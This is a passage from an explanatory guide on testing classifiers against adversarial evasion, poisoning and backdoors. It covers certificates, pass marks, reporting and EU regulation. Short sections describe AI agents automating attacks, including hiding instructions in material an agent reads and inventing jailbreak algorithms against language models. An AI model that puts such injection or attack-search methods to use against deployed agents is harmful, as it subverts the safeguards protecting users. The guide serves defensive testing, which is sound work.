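*APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, contains an example of the fourth sign. On one combination of benchmark and model, an automated adaptive attack did hardly any better than the original attacks. The researchers left this result out of their adaptive tests instead of reporting it as a success for their defence. They judged that the attack put too little pressure on the defence and wrote that a stronger one would be needed. They also found that a rival defence became more cautious under adaptive attack, stopping more attacks but completing fewer legitimate tasks, so a tester should measure both.

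A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak. The signs are less obvious when the loss has several parts and the gradient of one part dominates the others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an attack designed for this problem that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Re-testing by AI agents

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is a major reason so many defences get a weak test. AI agents have now automated part of this work, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate it because each defence needs its own attack.

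*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents attack image defences. It includes 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on attacking defences. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed budget so that the defended classifier misclassifies them. An attack succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original value.

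| Attacker | Simplified defences defeated | Published defences defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agents struggled largely with programming. The benchmark's first version, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) published a few months earlier under the same title, divides the task into four steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and made a many-step attack work on 11. No model tested defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. When a defence produced misleading gradients, the agents never found the right remedy.

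These results are from July 2025. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so current models would probably succeed more often. The results could also overstate the agents' ability, because researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences and an agent might have seen them in training. However, giving the agents those papers did not help much at the time.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents given more than 30 known attacks on language models, and a script for scoring new ones, invented attack algorithms that outperformed all of them. The paper argues that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Its attack got past four of five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks in an older benchmark, while the fifth, Progent,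 held.

An owner can therefore have an agent attack a defence before paying an expert to do it. The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports a cost of $0.51 to $3.74 per attempt, depending on the model. The owner can confirm a successful attack by running the altered inputs through the classifier. If the attack fails, the owner should check for the warning signs above, since the agent may not have got the code working.

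### Randomised smoothing

A proof ends the contest between defence and attack, within its limits. The most widely applicable method for proving that small changes to an input don't matter is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier that can cope with random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its exact guarantee. It works as follows:

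1. Choose a noise level σ, and train a classifier to recognise inputs with that much noise.
2. Make many copies of the input, and add fresh noise to every feature of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Classify all the copies and return the most common answer.
4. Use the counts to work out a cautious lower limit, p₁, on the probability of the most common class, and an upper limit, p₂, on the probability of any other.
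5. Compute the radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. No change with an L2 size below R can alter the answer. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, and R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap and the classifier must give many of the same answers on both. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible classifier, for a given p₁, is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of size d lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of 1.0 lowers it from 99% to 63%, and a change of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where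 the answer could flip.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies to the largest neural networks. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the two probabilities alone. For a linear classifier, the radius equals the true L2 distance to the decision boundary.

The guarantee requires extra computation for every prediction, because the probabilities are estimated from noisy copies of the input. Suppose the owner wants to be 99.9% sure of a certificate. If 200 noisy copies all get the same answer, the owner can conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.966, which gives a radius of 0.91 when σ is 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises to 1.60, but each prediction then takes 10,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

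More noise also makes the input harder to recognise. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the stated radius changes the label.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
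| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. An attacker who changes all 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet picture equally can change each by 1/388 of the full range, which is less than one level. The usual L∞ test on ImageNet allows changes of up to 4 levels to every value.

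### Proofs without random noise

A second type of certificate is deterministic and needs only one run of the classifier. It uses the Lipschitz constant, K, which is the most that the score can change for each unit of change in the input. The score can't reach zero within an L2 distance of |f(x)|/K from the input x. For the two-feature linear classifier, K is the length of the weight vector, 5, which gives the same distance of 0.4 as before.

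For a neural network, multiplying the constants of its layers gives a safe value for K, but often a uselessly large one. Ten layers that can each double the size of a change to their input give a K of 1,024, even if no real change would grow that much. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building a network from parts that never increase the distance between two inputs, so K is 1. This let them train networks with up to two billion weights, far larger than earlier ones of this type.

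| Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was trained on additional synthetic images. The ImageNet results come from two networks, one for each radius. At a radius of 1.0, Hu and colleagues improved on the previous best network of this type by about 8 points, but smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019. Their method is more attractive where a classifier must answer quickly or even a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable.

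Making a classifier provably robust still reduces its accuracy much more than adversarial training does. The best ordinary ImageNet model is right 91% of the time, compared with 57% for the better of the two certified ones. An owner who needs good accuracy on ordinary photographs could hardly accept that loss, although the loss on CIFAR-10 is much smaller.

### Outvoting planted data

Certificates against poisoning have to cover changes to the training data. The most popular approach is to train many classifiers on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026).

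In the simplest version, the owner splits the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. Each example is assigned to a part by a rule that depends only on that example, such as a hash of its content. An example that an attacker adds therefore goes into a single part and can change only one classifier's vote. At most, it can move one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two.

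Suppose 220 classifiers vote on a message, 160 for "spam" and 60 for "legitimate". Fifty planted examples could make the vote 110 to 110, so the prediction withstands 50 if ties go to the original winner and 49 if they don't. The proof holds whatever the planted examples contain and however they are labelled, as long as the learning algorithm always gives the same result from the same data. If the attacker can replace existing examples, the number halves, because removing the old example can affect one classifier and adding the new one can affect another.

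The size of the parts limits what the owner can prove. If the filter has 22,000 training messages, each of the 220 parts contains 100, and 50 planted messages make up 0.23% of the data. Even a unanimous vote withstands only 110 planted messages, or 0.5%. To prove anything against an attacker who controls 1% of the messages, the owner would need parts of no more than 50 messages. Classifiers trained on so few messages will make more mistakes, and their votes will be closer, so the certificates will cover fewer planted messages.

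Partition voting is a suitable defence against attacks that depend on a few examples, such as targeted poisoning. It is much less useful against an attacker who supplies several per cent of the data.

### A certificate against backdoors

A certificate against backdoors has to cover changes to both the training data and the later input. Rose and Oprea published one in October 2026 that extends randomised smoothing to the whole process of training and prediction:

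1. Draw a random sample of the training data.
2. Add random noise to each example in the sample, and if necessary change some of its labels at random.
3. Train a classifier on the result.
4. Add noise to the input and classify it.
5. Repeat this with thousands of samples, and take the most common answer.

The sampling discards most of the poison. If 2% of the training data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples contains two poisoned ones on average. The noise then helps hide any pattern in those two. The owner uses the vote to compute whether an attack could change the answer while staying within limits on the number of altered training examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the input.

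Rose and Oprea tested this on a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s. The attacker could alter the test image and 2% of the training images, each by an L2 distance of up to 1, but not the labels. Certified accuracy stayed above 45%. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise but doesn't sample, gave no useful guarantee once the attacker controlled more than 0.5% of the data.

This is real progress, but telling a 1 from a 7 is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition, and the certificate still covers fewer than half of the images. The budget is also too small for many known triggers. If black and white are 1 apart, a trigger of four pixels turned from black to white has an L2 size of 2, twice the limit. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for their tests on digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and describe this amount of training as a limitation. The benefit of the noise also disappears quickly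 as the allowed change to each training image grows. At a limit of 2, adding noise hardly improved the proof against poisoning alone compared with sampling only.

### What a proof leaves open

A certificate covers only the kind of change it specifies. A photo certified against every L2 change of size up to 1 may still be misclassified after a slight rotation or the blurring of a logo, because those changes usually have a much larger L2 size. The certificate also covers changes only up to a stated size, called the radius. Beyond the radius, the classifier may fail immediately or remain correct for some distance, and only an attack can show which.

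Certificates for files have a further difficulty, because the distance between two lists of features is a poor measure of an attacker's work. A useful certificate has to count changes that an attacker can make. The monotone detectors described earlier do this for added content. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) does it for models that read program code, by counting changes to identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. For a model detecting copied code, the average certificate covered changes to 2.39 identifiers, and the average sample had 8.20. This limit is easy to understand, but an attacker can easily exceed it by automatically renaming all of a program's variables.

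A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction was right. If a smoothed detector labels a malicious file harmless with a probability of 0.99, the file gets the same radius of 1.16 as a correctly classified one, and the proof guarantees that small changes to the file won't make the detector flag it. Similarly, 220 classifiers trained on similar data may all miss a new type of spam, and voting won't correct the error. Certified accuracy on a test set counts only correct predictions, but once the classifier is in use, nobody knows which of its certified answers are correct.

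The owner must also run the same system that the proof describes. With randomised smoothing, the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input. If the owner saves time by running the underlying classifier once on the input without added noise, the guarantee no longer applies.

A certified classifier therefore still needs attack tests, both within the certificate's budget and beyond it. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 59.4% to 81.7% in four tests. When the researchers attacked the detector with inputs designed using a different model, it withstood the attack on 91.4% to 100% of the inputs it had originally classified correctly. The proof may understate the detector's robustness, the attack may have been weak, or both. The two figures use different measures of change, so they can't be compared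 exactly. An adaptive attack on the smoothed detector itself, limited to the certified L2 radius, would narrow the range in which its true robustness could lie. If the attack changed more certified predictions than the stated error rate allows, the software that computes the certificates would have a fault.

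## Setting a pass mark, reporting the result and testing again

Attack tests and certificates give the owner a set of percentages. To choose a classifier, the owner also has to estimate how many attackers will adapt to it and how much harm each kind of error does.

### When the less accurate detector is better

Suppose a company is choosing between two malware detectors. Detector A catches 95% of unmodified malware, but attackers who adapt their files to it can turn 96% of those catches into misses. Detector B catches only 80% of unmodified malware, but attackers can't turn any of its catches into misses within the attack budget. B could be a monotone detector, which gives up some accuracy in return for its guarantee.

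If a is the share of malware whose makers adapt, A misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.96 × a = 0.05 + 0.912a

of all malware. B misses 0.20 whatever the value of a. The two are equal when 0.912a is 0.15, so B is better once a exceeds about 16%.

| Share of malware whose makers adapt | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 16.4% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 32% | 20% |
| 50% | 51% | 20% |

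The break-even point is only as reliable as the attack used to calculate it, and a weak attack favours the detector that is easier to evade. A weaker attack that evaded A 40% of the time would have put the break-even point at 39%. With an attack that succeeded less than 15% of the time, A would have looked better even if every attacker adapted.

The value of a can also change after the company makes its choice. Perhaps only 5% of malware makers adapt to the current detector because evading it is hard. If they discover that A is easy to evade, more of them will probably try. The company needs to estimate what a will be after A has been in use for some months.

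The company could also run both detectors and quarantine any file that either one flags. The pair would miss at most 5% of unmodified malware, because of A, and at most 20% of adapted malware, because of B. In total, it would miss no more than 0.05 + 0.15a of all malware, which is better than B alone unless every attacker adapts, and never worse than A. However, the company would get the false alarms of both detectors.

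### False alarms and rare attacks

Suppose that A wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and B wrongly flags 0.3%. If a million files include 1,000 malicious ones, B raises about 2,000 more false alarms than A. If missing one malicious file costs as much as r false alarms, B is better when

1,000 × r × (0.912a − 0.15) > 2,000.

The table gives the share of attackers who must adapt before B becomes the better choice.

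| Malicious files per million | A miss costs 10 false alarms | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38% | 19% | 17% |
| 100 | A is always better | 38% | 19% |

When malware is rarer, B's robustness prevents fewer misses, but harmless files still cause nearly as many false alarms. A robust detector is therefore hardest to justify where attacks are rare and do little harm. If one missed file could shut down the whole company, r might be in the tens of thousands, and false alarms would hardly affect the choice.

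### Choosing the pass mark

The owner should set the pass mark before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to choose one that the classifier has already met. A good starting point is the loss the owner can accept. Suppose the company can tolerate missing 20% of all malware and expects 30% of malware makers to adapt. For a detector that catches 95% of unmodified malware, the attack success rate s must satisfy

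0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 × s ≤ 0.20,

which gives a limit of about 53%. Detector A, at 96%, fails by a wide margin.

The measured rate should be far enough below the limit to allow for sampling error. If the tester attacks 200 detected files and 45% of them get through, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 52%. That is entirely below the limit, so the detector passes. If 50% get through, the interval runs from 43% to 57%, which extends above the limit. The company could then test more files or treat the result as a failure.

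The owner needs pass marks for ordinary detection and false alarms as well as for evasion, because a detector that flags everything would pass the evasion test. The evasion test needs a pass mark at more than one budget, because robustness can collapse just beyond the budget used in training. A backdoor test might require a detector trained on data containing 600 planted files to catch at least 95% of the triggered malware that a version trained on clean data catches.

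The owner has to set these numbers. In NIST's 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends heavily on the application.

### What the report has to contain

Readers can't judge a success rate unless they know how the tester obtained it. The table shows what a report on detector A might contain.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System under test | Version 4.2, trained on files up to September 30, with its usual settings and no other security software |
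| Threat model | The attacker owns a copy, sees only "clean" or "malicious", and cannot influence training |
| Attacks and settings | A search using decisions only, with five restarts per file, and a transfer attack from a substitute model |
| Budget | Up to 1 MB of added content and 2,000 queries per file; the altered file must still do its damage |
| Malicious files | The detector caught 475 of 500. Of those 475, 456 evaded it after alteration: 96%, with a 95% interval of 94% to 97% |
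| Harmless files | 100 false alarms on 100,000 files, or 0.1% |
| Adaptive attempts | Two. The first failed because the detector ignores content after the end of the program; the second put the content elsewhere |
| Outside the test | Poisoning, removal of content, and attackers who know the weights |

The report should include the failed attempt so that the next tester does not repeat it. The attempt also shows how much effort went into the attack, which matters most when the classifier passes. The report should also give the number of files the tester could not alter, and any of the signs of a weak attack described earlier. The tester should keep the altered files for later tests, but store them securely, since they are working malware that evades the product.

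The report should give results for each class because the choice of metric can hide a failure. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference in accuracy between ordinary and altered data. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that a model may therefore look more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others. A detector that calls every file harmless would show no drop in accuracy, even though it catches no malware. If a tenth of the test files are malicious, the attack lowers A's overall accuracy only from 99.4% to 90.3%, but the share of malware it catches falls from 95% to 4%.

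### When to test again

A result applies to one version of a system, facing the attacks known at the time. Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The owner retrains on new data | Ordinary accuracy, false alarms and a short evasion test |
| The owner changes the features or the steps that prepare the input | The full evasion test, with files that still work |
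| A new supplier provides data, labels or a ready-made model | The poisoning and backdoor tests |
| Outsiders gain access to scores or to a copy of the model | The query tests, or the white-box test if they have a copy |
| Someone publishes a new attack | That attack, adapted to the classifier, on a sample of detected inputs |

A detector that is retrained every month can't be given a full test each time. Its owner could run a short test on 100 detected files before releasing each version, and a full test once a year or after a major change. With samples of 100, a rise in attack success from 10% to 20% is about the smallest that can be distinguished from chance. If the short test shows a rise that large, the owner can keep using the old version while looking for the cause.

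The short test should include a newly run attack as well as the evasive files saved from earlier tests. The saved files are quick to check, but the detector may since have trained on them. The retraining experiments on PDF and Android malware showed that a detector can learn to stop one attack and remain vulnerable to others.

### What to watch between tests

The owner of detector A would most like to know whether the share of attackers who adapt is approaching 16%. Nobody can observe this share directly, but the malware that the detector missed is some evidence of it. The owner can find missed malware by rescanning last month's files with the detector's newest version and with other companies' products, then ask analysts which of it had been disguised.

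At the break-even point, A misses 20% of all malware. It would have missed 5% anyway, and attackers have disguised the other 15%, so three quarters of the misses are disguised files. If analysts find that only half of the misses are disguised, then a is about 5.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because a file disguised well enough to pass one detector may also pass the others and never reach the analysts.

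To detect poisoning, the owner can track how much of the training data comes from each supplier and how often analysts disagree with the labels. An availability attack could cause a sudden rise in false alarms on one type of file, but so could a new version of a popular program. Query logs can show that an attacker is searching for a file that evades the classifier. The owner should decide in advance which readings will trigger a new test, because slow poisoning can keep each month's change too small to attract attention.

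### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers evasion and poisoning in one paragraph. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "resilient" against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and model evasion.

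The article requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no test or threshold. It leaves measurement to benchmarks, whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the law cannot require complex models to resist every attack. They think the standard is slightly lower for attacks than for faults, because systems must be "resilient" to attacks but "as resilient as possible" to faults. They also think the article requires a separate assessment of each component, so testing only the complete system might not be enough.

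These duties would probably not apply to most of the classifiers discussed here. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems that could seriously harm people in areas such as education, employment or law enforcement. A classifier that helps decide who gets into university could count as high-risk, but an ordinary spam filter would not.

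The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of the area in which people use them;
- August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

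Providers can keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new requirements, until its design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention routine retraining, so a provider that retrains its classifier every month should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

The law also applies between tests. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, providers of high-risk systems must still have a monitoring system and a monitoring plan for products on the market. The Commission no longer has to impose a standard form for the plan, but it has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template.

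### Standards and guidance

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the law leaves out. Companies don't have to follow them, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the Commission accepts a European standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

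The standard for evasion and poisoning, *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. It has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that trigger a new test, and documentation. Its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for different kinds of classifier. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in writing. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

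The draft's definitions could also leave gaps in a test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". A provider who followed the definition and tested only small changes would miss the cropped logos and missing company names that real phishers use. (The draft also gives "causative attack" as another name for data poisoning, as NIST's 2019 draft did.)

DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments on the draft until July 15, 2026, and the CEN and CENELEC catalogue lists January 12, 2027 as the standard's publication date. The standard may appear without a final vote, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary shortcut for AI standards that lets a draft skip the vote if it does well in the consultation. Any comments are then left for the next version. On November 27, 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how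 these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission has already accepted one standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on October 19, 2026. That was about a year after the consultation on the draft. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be listed in the spring of 2027, giving providers some months to use it before the first duties begin.

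A high-risk AI system can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. This applies only to the extent that the system's declaration of conformity under that law covers what Article 15 requires. In August 2026 ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, started the approval process for 17 standards supporting the act, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026). The first European standard supporting the act was published on November 18, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A provider who relies on the act should check that the declaration covers poisoning and evasion, since general software security does not stop either.

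The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Force | Use to a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Names the attacks but sets no test or threshold |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | None yet; voluntary once published | Covers tests, retesting and documentation |
| EN 18286 | Listed in the Official Journal | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | Covers quality management |
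| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft when prEN 18282 cited it in May 2026 | Voluntary | Source of the European draft's definition of data poisoning |
| NIST's 2025 edition | Final | Voluntary | Gives names and identifiers for attacks |
| NIST's November 2026 edition | Draft, open for comment until December 18 | Voluntary | Updates the names and adds attacks on agents |

NIST intends its new edition to inform other standards and future practice guides. The new edition uses the term "SI" (Super Intelligence), the US administration's name for all AI, which covers simple spam filters as well as the most advanced models. Neither NIST edition creates a legal duty to test.

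Checklists turn these texts into tasks, but they can make compliance look easier than it is. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could answer yes after running one weak attack. How the provider tested, including which adaptive attacks it tried, matters far more than whether a report exists.

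### Is a test worth having?

Passing a test can make an owner feel safe without making the classifier any safer. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had all passed their designers' own tests, and a designer who knows which attacks a test will use can prepare for only those.

But owners who skip the test are usually confident too, because their classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a weak attack evades detector A only 10% of the time. The company would then choose A, as it would have without the test. The weak test makes things worse only if it leads the company to do something riskier, such as cancelling the analysts' checks or accepting a more dangerous use. Listing what the test left out in the report reduces this danger, though some managers will read only that the detector passed.

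A failed test is also much stronger evidence than a passed one. It proves that the weakness exists, even if the attack was crude, so the owner can act on it immediately.

Testing may also be wasteful if other safeguards will catch whatever the classifier misses. Suppose other security software stops 90% of the malware that gets past either detector, so that a miss does as much harm on average as 10 false alarms instead of 100. With 1,000 malicious files per million, the break-even share of adapting attackers rises from 19% to 38%. With only 100 per million, A is better however many attackers adapt, so an expensive evasion test would not change the choice.

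The weak point of this argument is the 90% figure, which the owner may have measured on unmodified malware. A disguise that defeats the classifier may also defeat the second safeguard, especially if both rely on similar features. In some systems, such as Chrome's phishing protection, the second check runs only if the classifier flags the input. Before paying for a full test, the owner can check the claim by sending a few dozen evasive files through the complete system. If the other safeguards stop nearly all of them, the money is probably better spent on maintaining those safeguards.
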